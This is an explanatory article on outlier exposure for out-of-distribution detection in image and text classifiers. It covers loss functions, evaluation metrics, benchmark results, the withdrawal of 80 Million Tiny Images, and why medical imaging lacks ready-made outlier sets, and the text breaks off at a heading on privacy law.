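# Choosing outlier training data for out-of-distribution detection in medicine and other specialised fields

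## How outlier exposure trains a detector

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model is unlike the data the model learned from. Without it, a model can diagnose disease in images it wasn't trained to interpret. CheXnet, a widely used neural network that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, was trained only on chest X-rays. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) gave it X-rays of other body parts, and it labelled a knee as having lung disease. A knee X-ray can reach the model when a patient has several body parts X-rayed and someone mixes up the labels. If the software also sorts X-rays by urgency, a confident false alarm about the knee can make a patient with a collapsed lung wait longer.

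Outlier exposure (OE) trains a network against this failure. The network still learns its normal task, but it also learns to give low confidence on example inputs from outside that task.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same kind of source as the training data and have the same classes. All other data are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) defines two ways that data can depart from the training distribution. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. Under semantic shift, P(Y|X) changes, typically because a class appears that was not in the training set.

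*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides medical test sets that illustrate these terms. One of its classifiers takes brain MRI scans of a single type (T1-weighted) and separates people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. A scan from a scanner model held out of training is a covariate shift, since the anatomy and the two possible labels are the same and only the look of the image differs. A scan of a brain with a stroke lesion is a semantic shift, because neither label describes it. The stroke scan is also near-OOD, meaning that it closely resembles the ID data, whereas an MRI scan of the heart or the abdomen is far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect, and in medicine they are probably more dangerous. If a system confidently classifies an unseen disease as a known one, the error can lead to the wrong treatment, and a person looking at the scan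 is less likely to notice the problem because the scan shows the expected body part.

Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift alone should make an input an outlier. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the common rule that it should not, because the class is known and the classifier should be able to handle the input. Gutbrod and colleagues object that medical training sets are often too small for a model to handle such shifts, and that flagging an image from an unfamiliar scanner may then be more useful. Some inputs are also hard to categorise. If a classifier was trained on MRI, a CT scan of the same patient's head keeps its Alzheimer's label, so the strict rule treats it as only a covariate shift. However, brain shrinkage shows up less clearly on CT, and features learned from MRI may not apply. Gutbrod and colleagues count the CT scan as near-OOD.

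The dispute matters in practice because *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that existing detectors rely heavily on appearance, though they are meant to detect new classes. Such a detector can do well on far-OOD tests and still reject an image of a familiar disease when it comes from an unfamiliar machine.

### Scoring an input, and scoring the detector

Most classifiers end in a softmax. The last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Take a skin-lesion classifier with three classes: mole, melanoma and keratosis (a benign, scaly growth). Logits of 3.4, 0.85 and 0 become probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The three always add up to one, whatever the picture shows, so a photograph of a rash has to share out its probability among three diagnoses that are all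 wrong. (CheXnet is different here. It gives each condition an independent probability, since one patient can have several, and it failed on the knee all the same.)

The exponential makes matters worse by turning a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. But they also found that the highest class probability tends to be lower on outliers than on correctly classified ID inputs, so it can still be used to rank inputs even though its value is a poor measure of confidence. Their maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector uses the negative of this probability as its OOD score and flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. The detector is post-hoc, meaning that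 it works on an already trained classifier and needs no outliers in training.

Papers on OOD detection often measure detector quality with AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector finds 95% of the positives.

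For example, suppose the highest class probability is 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.70 on four ID images, and 0.92, 0.60 and 0.45 on three outliers. The outlier has the lower confidence in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of an ID image and an outlier, so the AUROC is about 92%. If outliers are the positive class, the detector must flag all three to reach a 95% true positive rate, so it flags everything at or below 0.92. That includes the ID image at 0.70, so FPR95 is one in four, or 25%. If ID images are the positive class, the detector must accept all four, so it accepts everything at or above 0.70. That includes the outlier at 0.92, so FPR95 is one in three, or 33%.

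The detector and the images were the same in both calculations. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive. FPR95 does, and papers differ in their choice. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which gave the method its name, counts outliers as positive. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) count ID inputs as positive. Gutbrod and colleagues state that outliers are positive but then fix the threshold at 95% of ID data. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without comment, and *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that some papers never state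 which version they used.

Both versions of FPR95 are reasonable measures, but their values can't be compared with each other. When outliers are the positives, FPR95 is the share of ordinary scans that a clinic would have to review unnecessarily in order to catch 95% of the outliers. When ID inputs are the positives, it is the share of outliers that the system lets through when it accepts 95% of ordinary scans. The second version has the advantage that a hospital can set its threshold without any outliers.

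### The training objective

Outlier exposure adds one term to the usual loss. For a classifier with K classes, training minimises

loss = average over ID data of [ −ln f_y(x) ] + λ × average over outliers of [ H(U; f(x′)) ]

In the first term, f_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y of an ID example x, so this is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, x′ comes from the auxiliary outlier set, U is the uniform distribution that gives every class 1/K, and H is the cross-entropy between U and the network's output p:

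H(U; p) = −(1/K) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K)

If the auxiliary set for the three-class skin classifier includes the photograph of a rash, the output (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) gives a loss of (0.105 + 2.659 + 3.507) / 3, or about 2.09. Nearly all of this loss comes from the two classes to which the network gave low probabilities. A less confident output of (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) gives a loss of 1.26. The uniform output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has the lowest possible confidence, gives the minimum loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The loss on an outlier therefore never reaches zero, but the remaining 1.10 is a constant and has no effect on training.

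The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is p − 1/K, here +0.57, −0.26 and −0.30, so gradient descent lowers the logit for "mole" and raises the other two. On a labelled ID image of a mole, the first term instead raises the "mole" logit. The network can keep both terms low only by learning features that distinguish ID images from outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly used the method to fine-tune a finished classifier, which means training it for a short extra round, though they report that training with outliers from the start can work even better. They used a separate set of validation outliers to choose λ so that classification accuracy hardly suffered, and set it to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. At test time they used the MSP score unchanged. They took the test outliers from datasets other than the auxiliary set, because otherwise the test would only measure how well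 the network had memorised its training outliers.

They also mention that when some classes are much more common than others, the target on outliers could be the class frequencies instead of the uniform distribution. This option matters more in medicine than it did for them, because medical datasets are often imbalanced. But if 80% of the lesions are moles, a network that matches this target exactly will give outliers a highest probability of 0.80, and the plain MSP score would then need replacing or at least adjusting.

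What does the network converge to, given unlimited data and a perfect fit? Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the answer:

f_y(x) = p(ID|x) × p(y|x, ID) + (1 − p(ID|x)) / K

Here p(ID|x) is the probability that x came from the ID data rather than the auxiliary set, and p(y|x, ID) is what an ideal ordinary classifier would output. The result is a weighted average of that output and a uniform distribution over the classes, with more weight on the uniform distribution when x is more likely to be an outlier. If the ideal classifier gives (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and the input is equally likely to be ID or an outlier, the highest probability falls from 0.90 to about 0.62.

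The formula also shows that the score cannot separate an ambiguous ID image from an OOD one. If a skin lesion could equally well be any of the three diagnoses, the output is one third for each class, however certain it is that the image is ID. This may not matter to a clinic that sends both kinds of image to a dermatologist, but it would matter to one that wants to count unseen diseases.

### Energy margins and reject classes

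The first main variant replaces the highest probability with an energy score. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines the energy of an input as E(x) = −ln(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K), where the z are the logits. (The general formula includes a temperature, which the paper recommends leaving at 1.) The energy reflects the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. For example, logits of (3.4, 0.85, 0) and (13.4, 10.85, 10) give identical probabilities but energies of about −3.5 and −13.5. Ordinary training tends to push energy down on ID data, so a high energy suggests an outlier. To widen the gap, Liu and colleagues add two penalties to the classification loss: the square of any amount by which an ID input's energy exceeds a margin m_in, and the square of any amount by which an outlier's energy falls below a margin m_out. For CIFAR-10, a standard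 set of small photographs in ten classes, they used margins of −23 and −5. With these margins, an outlier with energy −3.5 incurs no penalty, while one with energy −13.5 incurs a penalty of about 72 before weighting. This variant does not require uniform class probabilities on outliers, but it has two margins to tune as well as λ.

The other variant gives the classifier a reject class, an extra output numbered K+1 that means "none of the known classes". Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, label every auxiliary outlier K+1 and train with ordinary cross-entropy. This requires no λ and no change to the loss function. At test time the system flags an input when the probability of the reject class passes a threshold. The usual objection is that outliers need not resemble each other, yet the reject class has only one weight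 vector. It might therefore respond only to inputs that lie in roughly one direction from the known data and miss the others. Thulasidasan and colleagues accept this in theory but argue from their experiments that it does little harm. Hendrycks and colleagues had also tried a reject class and found it less competitive than uniform outputs, so the evidence is mixed.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, with a perfect fit, the energy score and the reject-class probability both rank inputs by p(ID|x), the probability that an input is in-distribution, while standard outlier exposure also uses the classifier's certainty about the class. Ranking by p(ID|x) alone is optimal if the outliers met in use come from the same distribution as the auxiliary set. Otherwise, class certainty is useful additional evidence because it depends less on which outliers went into training. For an unknown situation,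 the paper's safest options include training with a reject class but scoring by the highest probability among the known classes. The methods differed only slightly when trained in the same way, which suggests that the choice of outliers deserves more attention than the choice of loss.

### The assumption underneath

Outlier exposure and both variants assume that the cues which separate ID data from the auxiliary set will also separate ID data from outliers that nobody collected. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as an empirical finding. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that one cannot assume the training outliers are related to those a model will meet in use. In their formulas, p(ID|x) compares how probable x is under the ID data with how probable it is under the auxiliary set. If neither source would ever produce x, both probabilities are zero and p(ID|x) is undefined, so the output depends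 on how the particular network extrapolates.

The network may extrapolate from the wrong feature. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues got much better detection after processing the auxiliary text to look more like the ID text. They explain that without this step, a network may pick up easy cues that reveal which source an example came from, and so minimise the loss without learning what its designers intended. The same could happen with the chest X-ray classifier. If every training outlier were a colour photograph, checking for colour would be enough to satisfy both terms of the loss, and the detector might then miss a knee X-ray, which is as grey as a chest X-ray.

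## Why large general image and text collections work for everyday tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure in 2018, taking their outliers from large collections of web images and Wikipedia text that other researchers had built for other purposes. Training on these outliers made detection much better on ordinary photographs and prose, even when the test outliers looked nothing like the training ones, but it helped little with outliers very close to the in-distribution data.

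### The original experiments

For classifiers of very small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour pictures from the web. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes; and SVHN, which has digits from photographs of house numbers. The tiny pictures were too coarse for Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene), so the outliers for those datasets came from ImageNet-22K, which has photographs in about 22,000 categories. Three text classifiers sorted newsgroup posts by topic (20 Newsgroups), questions by type (TREC) and film reviews by sentiment (SST). Their outliers were single sentences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

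To keep training and test outliers apart, the researchers removed all CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They also removed ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-22K; many image classifiers are trained on this 1,000-class subset. The table gives the AUROC of the MSP detector before and after fine-tuning with outliers, averaged over eight to ten sets of test outliers per task.

| ID data | Auxiliary outlier set | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
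|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | WikiText-2 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| TREC | WikiText-2 | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| SST | WikiText-2 | 61.6 | 89.3 |

These averages combine widely varying results. Some of the test outliers were computer-generated noise, and the original Tiny ImageNet classifier was more confident on Gaussian noise than on its own images (AUROC 33.7%), which lowers the starting average. Gains on real photographs were also large, for example from 70.4% to 98.5% on close-ups of textures. But two of the near-OOD tests showed almost no gain. The CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7% against CIFAR-10 images, and the Places365 classifier's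 rose from 61.5% to 63.1% against 69 kinds of scene absent from its training. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved more against CIFAR-100 images, from 87.9% to 93.3%.

Fine-tuning with outliers raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, while FPR95 (with outliers as positives) fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Training from scratch with outliers gave an error rate of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.2%, but took more computing time. Hendrycks and colleagues also improved detection by replacing MSP with a score that uses all the class probabilities, namely their cross-entropy with the uniform distribution. On Places365, this change cut FPR95 from 28.2% to 19.6% without further training.

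The method also worked on models that have no classes. A density model estimates how probable an input is under its training data, so it should give outliers low probabilities. One trained on CIFAR-10 instead gave images of house numbers higher probabilities than CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of only 15.8%. Fine-tuning it to give web pictures lower probabilities raised the AUROC to 75.8%. For a language model that predicts news text word by word, using Wikipedia text as the outlier data raised the average AUROC from 81.2% to 99.2%.

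### What makes an auxiliary set good

Hendrycks and colleagues tested how the diversity of outliers affects detection by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from a limited number of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. AUPR depends on how common outliers are, and with one for every five ID images, guessing would give about 17%. Ten outlier classes gave an AUPR of 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%. Adding classes beyond fifty barely helped. In the main experiment, the same kind of classifier scored 59.2% when trained without outliers and 90.5% when trained with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.

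This test does not fully separate diversity from size. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so if the researchers used whole classes, thirty classes also supplied three times as many images as ten. Two of their other results separate the two better. Using CIFAR-10 as the outlier set for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on the baseline, although CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A sample of 50,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the much larger samples in the main experiments, which themselves used only about 1% of the collection because fine-tuning was short. With about the same number of images, a random selection from the web therefore improved detection far more than pictures of ten kinds of object.

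Artificial outliers worked poorly. When the researchers used ID images with added noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier alongside a GAN that produced images near its decision boundary raised AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and FPR95 got worse. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real web pictures then raised AUROC to 97.2%. Later researchers have had more success with altered images, so the 2018 result is evidence only against these two methods.

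The evidence is mixed on how closely training outliers must resemble the ID data. The text experiments needed preprocessing to make the outliers resemble the ID text, but the source of the prose hardly mattered. For film reviews, books from Project Gutenberg gave an AUROC of 90.1%, against 89.3% for Wikipedia. The house-number classifier improved when its training outliers were photographs of natural scenes. Its AUROC rose from 96.4% to 99.8% on icons and emojis, which resemble neither house numbers nor landscapes. That was an easy test, since the baseline was already high, but it shows that training outliers need not look like the ID data or the test outliers.

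Close outliers can still be more useful. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared three outlier sets for CIFAR-100 classifiers, using Tiny ImageNet as the test. House numbers helped least, CIFAR-10 helped more, and a set of images chosen to lie near CIFAR-100 helped most. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave extra weight to the outliers that were hardest for their network, detection improved on the most difficult test outliers and got slightly worse on noise. Training only on close outliers may therefore leave a detector weak on more distant ones.

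### How few outliers are enough

Outlier collections of 50,000 images work nearly as well as those of 80 million, and *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) tested how much smaller they can be. It used a simpler task called one-versus-rest anomaly detection, in which one class, such as airplanes, counts as normal and all other classes count as anomalies at test time. Liznerski and colleagues trained an ordinary two-class network to separate the normal class from random web pictures that contained none of the test anomalies. With the full outlier collections, the network reached an average AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on 30 ImageNet classes, compared with 94.3% and 91.6% for the best earlier method that used neither outliers nor a pretrained network.

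About 256 random outliers were enough to beat the earlier method on the ImageNet classes. These networks were trained from scratch, so the result does not depend on features learned from another large dataset.

Liznerski and colleagues then used a search algorithm to find the best and worst single outliers to train with. The best gave an average AUROC of 79.3% on ImageNet classes and the worst gave 26.3%, far below chance. The search picked outliers by their test results, so a practitioner could not find the best one in advance. The range matters more than the top figure because it shows how much the performance of a very small set depends on which images it contains. The best result came from a one-class method, which pulls normal images towards a central point in the network's feature space and pushes outliers away from it. This method beat the two-class network when there were fewer than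 about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10, or about 32 on ImageNet. With more outliers, the choice of method made little difference.

Single outliers with colours similar to the normal images were more often among the worst. This seems to contradict the finding that close outliers train better detectors, but the numbers of outliers were very different. A plausible explanation, which neither paper tested, is that a detector learns little about other kinds of images from one outlier that resembles the normal class, but can learn the boundary of that class in detail from thousands of them.

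The figure of 256 also comes from an unusually easy setting. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task, treating one class as anomalous and all the others as normal, the networks needed more outliers to do well. A classifier for several diagnoses is closer to this reversed task because its ID data also mix groups that look different.

CLIP is a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to place each image near its own caption in a shared feature space. Liznerski and colleagues used it to detect anomalies without any further training. They compared each test image with two captions, "a photo of a" followed by the name of the normal class, and "a photo of something", and treated a better match with the second as a sign of an anomaly. This gave an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.88% on the ImageNet classes, without any example outliers or normal images. Fine-tuning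 with outliers raised the figures to 99.6% and 99.90%.

CLIP already did so well on ordinary photographs that outliers added almost nothing. On handwritten digits, CLIP alone scored only 59.0%, and fine-tuning it with outlier characters, including handwritten letters, raised this to 96.0%. The pretrained network could replace outlier exposure only where its pretraining had covered the material well. CLIP was also trained on images of a vast number of everyday objects, probably including many of the supposed anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern, but note that CLIP's developers found only a small average drop in performance after removing images that overlapped with their tests. Either way, the method still relies on a large general collection, but as pretraining data instead of as the outlier set.

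### Why breadth helps

Large general collections most likely work for everyday tasks because they contain things similar to the outliers a classifier will encounter. For a classifier of cats and trucks, those outliers will mostly be photographs of other things, such as chairs, beaches or birthday cakes, and a large web collection contains pictures of these or similar things. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman's *80 million tiny images* describes collecting 79,302,017 images for 75,062 English nouns, and calls the images available online "a dense sampling of the visual world". A random sample from such a collection provides a wide range of relevant examples to contrast with the ID data. For text, Wikipedia similarly covers most subjects that a stray document might be about.

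In Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula, p(ID|x) is the probability that an input x is in-distribution. Almost any photograph the classifier might receive could also have appeared in the auxiliary set, so training fits p(ID|x) over most of the region where it will be needed, and the network has to extrapolate much less.

A second advantage is that the ID images and the outliers had the same resolution and came from the same collection process. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the OpenOOD benchmark suite, points out that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are themselves subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. A network therefore had to separate ID images from outliers by what the pictures showed, because file quality and image size did not distinguish them. The image data already matched in this way, whereas the text experiments needed preprocessing to achieve it.

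Researchers have shown that training on varied outliers works better than training on a narrow set of similar size, and that the benefit extends to kinds of outlier absent from training. It is still a conjecture that the outliers surround the ID data in the network's feature space, and some results fit this idea badly. Landscapes do not surround house numbers in any obvious sense. Liznerski and colleagues found that a network trained only to separate cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that are not cars, even though none of the test anomalies were beavers. Performance rose as they added more outlier classes, but they concluded that diversity mattered less than one might expect.

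Another possibility is that any reasonably varied set of outliers makes the network learn what is typical of the ID data. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly write that exposure teaches "a more conservative concept of the inliers". The two accounts are compatible, and how much each explains may depend on the task. Images of a single class, such as cars, look alike enough that a network can learn what is typical from almost any set of outliers, while ten or a hundred classes leave more room for outliers between them.

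Both accounts predict that random photographs should fail as outliers when the anomaly is a small change to a familiar object, because a network can learn to recognise the photographs without learning the relevant detail. It can distinguish a cat from an intact screw, for instance, without using the screw's thread. Liznerski and colleagues tested this prediction on MVTec-AD, a set of factory photographs in which, for example, intact screws are normal and damaged screws are anomalies. With all of ImageNet-22K as outliers, the two-class network reached an AUROC of about 66% and the one-class method about 70%, while the best methods of the time scored around 99%. Varying the number of outlier photographs had little effect.

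### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

80 Million Tiny Images, the collection behind the best-known results, is no longer available. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found in *Large Datasets* that it used racist and misogynistic slurs as category names. Its creators had taken their list of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and downloaded matching pictures automatically. The Next Web (2020) reported on July 1 of that year that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had removed the dataset after The Register, a technology news site, alerted the university. The creators apologised and said that the collection was too large, and its pictures too small, for manual inspection to fix it reliably. According to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*, they also said that the dataset would stay offline and asked researchers to stop using it.

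*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) treats the case as an example of the limits of big data, since a small number of bad items can cancel the advantage of size. Outlier exposure ignores the category names, so the pictures entered training but the slurs did not. Prabhu and Birhane quote the creators' estimate that 23% of the images contained people, and none of those people had consented. Liznerski and colleagues warn that the choice of outlier images could bias a model towards treating certain things as anomalous. If many of the outliers show people, a network could learn that a person in the picture is a sign of abnormality.

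A collection that is hard to inspect may also contain images of the classes the network is meant to recognise, which can affect detection. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the collection, but its search terms included tens of thousands of nouns, so it almost certainly still contained other pictures of cats and trucks. Training therefore discouraged confident predictions on these pictures. The strong results suggest that this contamination did little harm, presumably because ten ordinary classes make up a small part of such a broad collection.

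Liznerski and colleagues still used the dataset in 2022 because they needed results comparable with earlier work. The following year, Zhang and colleagues built replacements with published class lists. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, then used WordNet to remove 203 classes related to the CIFAR ones. The remaining 597 classes form a set called TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class part of ImageNet-1K, the outliers are the other 800 classes. They excluded overlap between training and test outliers because the first version of OpenOOD had allowed it, which turned outlier detection into ordinary classification of known categories.

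### Results on current benchmarks

Outlier exposure still works with these replacement sets, but its advantage shrinks as the ID data become more varied. Zhang and colleagues report the following AUROC values, each averaged over three training runs.

| ID data | Near-OOD, MSP (%) | Near-OOD, outlier exposure (%) | Far-OOD, MSP (%) | Far-OOD, outlier exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
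| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure gained 1.5 points on near-OOD images and lost about one point on far-OOD images. The post-hoc detector ASH reached 93.9% on the same far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues did not run outlier exposure on the full ImageNet-1K because they could not easily find training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers, and no method of this type had yet succeeded there.

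The large near-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 also calls for some caution, because Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, comes from ImageNet, as does TIN-597. Their classes differ, but a network might still pick up something that ImageNet pictures have in common. This could explain why the gain is eight points here, while Hendrycks and colleagues gained only 0.3 points against CIFAR-10 alone.

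*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares plain outlier exposure with post-hoc detectors. On CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary set, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 97.5%, against 95.9% for Mahalanobis++, the best post-hoc detector tested. On ImageNet-1K, with outliers from a version of ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis++ did better, scoring 88.1% against 81.6% for outlier exposure.

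Their own method, RecOE, reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10 and 91.1% on ImageNet-1K. It uses the outliers to shape the network's internal features instead of its class probabilities. Each image gives a feature vector, and training fits two low-dimensional subspaces to these vectors, one for ID images and one for outliers. For a new image, RecOE measures how much of the vector is lost when it is projected onto each subspace. The score is

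S(x) = E_aux(x) − E_in(x)

where E_aux and E_in are the squared losses for the outlier and ID subspaces. An ID image should fit its own subspace well and the other badly, so a low S marks an outlier. On near-OOD images RecOE scored 88.5% and Mahalanobis++ 81.5%; on far-OOD images Mahalanobis++ was slightly ahead, with 94.8% against 93.6%. A lighter version, which leaves the network unchanged and learns only the subspaces, still reached 88.2% overall on ImageNet-1K.

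So outliers can still help on a large and varied task, if training makes better use of them than the original loss does. The size of the benefit is less certain. The post-hoc detectors ran on an ImageNet network with 68.7% classification accuracy, while the networks fine-tuned with outliers had accuracies of about 73% to 76%, so the comparison also reflects differences between the networks. The CIFAR-10 tests include resized images from the scene dataset LSUN, and Zhang and colleagues had dropped a resized LSUN set from their benchmark because visible artefacts made detection trivial. RecOE also lost its lead on AUROC when Shen and colleagues took both the ID data (100 classes) and the outliers (800 classes) from ImageNet-1K. It scored 80.8%, against 85.8% for plain outlier exposure, although it accepted fewer outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

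For text, the usual broad collection is now C4, a large body of web pages. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) studies models that summarise or translate, which have no fixed list of classes and so no class probabilities to flatten. Its detector uses the model's internal representation of each word or word fragment, and it can be trained with no outliers, a few or many. On a model that summarises news articles, the version trained without outliers let through 4.7% of outliers while accepting 95% of ID texts, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method tested.

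The detector is designed to work with small outlier sets because broad ones are not always available. A system that translates from a less widely spoken language cannot draw on a web-sized collection of varied text in that language. Engineers who listen for defects in industrial machines can record plenty of normal running, but faults are rare, so it is much harder to build a large and diverse set of faulty recordings.

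## Why medicine has no ready-made outlier collection

Medical imaging, like machine monitoring, has many examples of common cases and few of rare ones. A medical outlier set also needs expert labels and legal permission, and must suit one particular classifier. Web photographs avoid most of these problems, but a network can tell them from scans without learning anything about disease.

### Three kinds of clinical outlier

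Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, describe three cases in which a diagnostic system should reject an image. The image may be unrelated to the task, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest X-ray classifier. It may be incorrectly acquired, for example blurred or taken from the side when the classifier is meant for frontal views. Or it may be correctly acquired but show a disease that was absent from the training data.

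Unrelated images are mostly far-OOD, and unseen diseases are near-OOD. Wrongly acquired images, such as blurred X-rays, are mostly examples of covariate shift because the disease labels still apply, even if the classifier can no longer assign them reliably.

Whether an image is an outlier depends on the classifier. Cao and colleagues trained one chest X-ray classifier on frontal views and another on side views, so a side view was an outlier only for the first. Hendrycks and colleagues could use 80 Million Tiny Images with three classifiers, but researchers would need to check, and perhaps rebuild, a set of medical outliers for each new classifier.

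The benchmark also had one classifier for detecting diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) in photographs of the retina and another for detecting cancer in microscope slides of lymph nodes. The unrelated images included ordinary photographs, handwritten digits and random noise, plus X-rays of other body parts for the chest classifiers. Each chest classifier was trained on ten conditions. Four others served as unseen diseases: an enlarged heart, a nodule, a mass and a collapsed lung.

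Cao and colleagues adjusted each detector on some outliers before the test, but took the test outliers from other datasets or diseases. For example, to test detection of unseen diseases on chest X-rays, they adjusted the detector on one of the four conditions and tested it on the other three. They repeated each experiment ten times and used equal numbers of ID images and outliers, so guessing would be right half the time.

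Many detectors were adequate at spotting unrelated and wrongly acquired images, except on the lymph-node slides. On chest X-rays with unseen diseases, no detector was significantly more accurate than guessing, so real images of one unseen disease had not helped them recognise the other three. This suggests that a few examples of one disease are a poor substitute for a broad outlier set. Outlier exposure with such images might still help, because it changes the classifier's own features, whereas these detectors worked with a finished classifier, a separately trained network or the raw images.

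The most accurate detector on average was also one of the simplest, a two-class model trained to separate ID images from outliers using the trained classifier's features. Cao and colleagues suspect it did well because, for the tests with unrelated images, they trained it on three outlier datasets together. That fits the earlier evidence from photographs that varied outliers work better than narrow ones.

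### Why suitable scans are hard to collect

If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a region of a million people would have about ten patients, and some of them would never have had the relevant scan. Cao and colleagues could not test for unseen diseases on lymph-node slides "due to lack of available data". Outlier exposure also needs a second set of such images for training, separate from the test set. Dermatology is better placed than most fields because its public collections include some rare conditions.

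Labels are expensive because an expert has to check what each image shows. The cost is highest in segmentation, where the model assigns a label to every pixel. Wang, MacCormac and colleagues (2026) write in *Label tree semantic losses for rich multi-class medical image segmentation* that annotators often mark only part of an image to save time. They may leave a region blank because it is ambiguous or they ran out of time, so a blank region can still contain a tissue that the model should recognise. Treating every blank region as an outlier would teach the model to reject some of its own classes. Wang and colleagues also call finding an additional dataset to serve as OOD data "a difficult and time-consuming process".

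Whole images have a similar problem, because patients often have more than one condition. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise a collapsed lung, and a developer uses X-rays of rib fractures as outliers. A broken rib can puncture a lung, so some of the fracture images will also show a collapsed lung. On those images, outlier exposure penalises the network for a correct and confident diagnosis. Removing those images requires complete labels and leaves a set that is less like the patients a hospital sees. The ID data can be contaminated too. PadChest, a public X-ray collection in Cao and colleagues' benchmark, has labels for 117 findings, but their classifiers learned only ten conditions. An image of a known disease may therefore also show something the classifier has not learned.

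Some public medical datasets are very small. Wang and colleagues mention a set of dental images from 30 people, with labels for 35 types of tissue, and a set of 506 images of organs from 20 pigs. Both contain hyperspectral images, which record dozens or hundreds of bands of light instead of the usual three colours. Chest X-ray collections are much larger. The one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has 112,120 images, but these came from one institution, so they reflect its equipment, patients and way of taking X-rays. More images from the same place wouldn't add much variety in these.

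Because of difficulties like these, some researchers make artificial outliers instead. Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2022) did so in *Know Your Space* because carefully chosen, diverse outlier sets are not always available. In slides about the same work, Mubarka, Anirudh and colleagues add that when data are scarce, even ordinary ID images are hard to set aside for adjusting a detector.

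### Privacy law and shared collections

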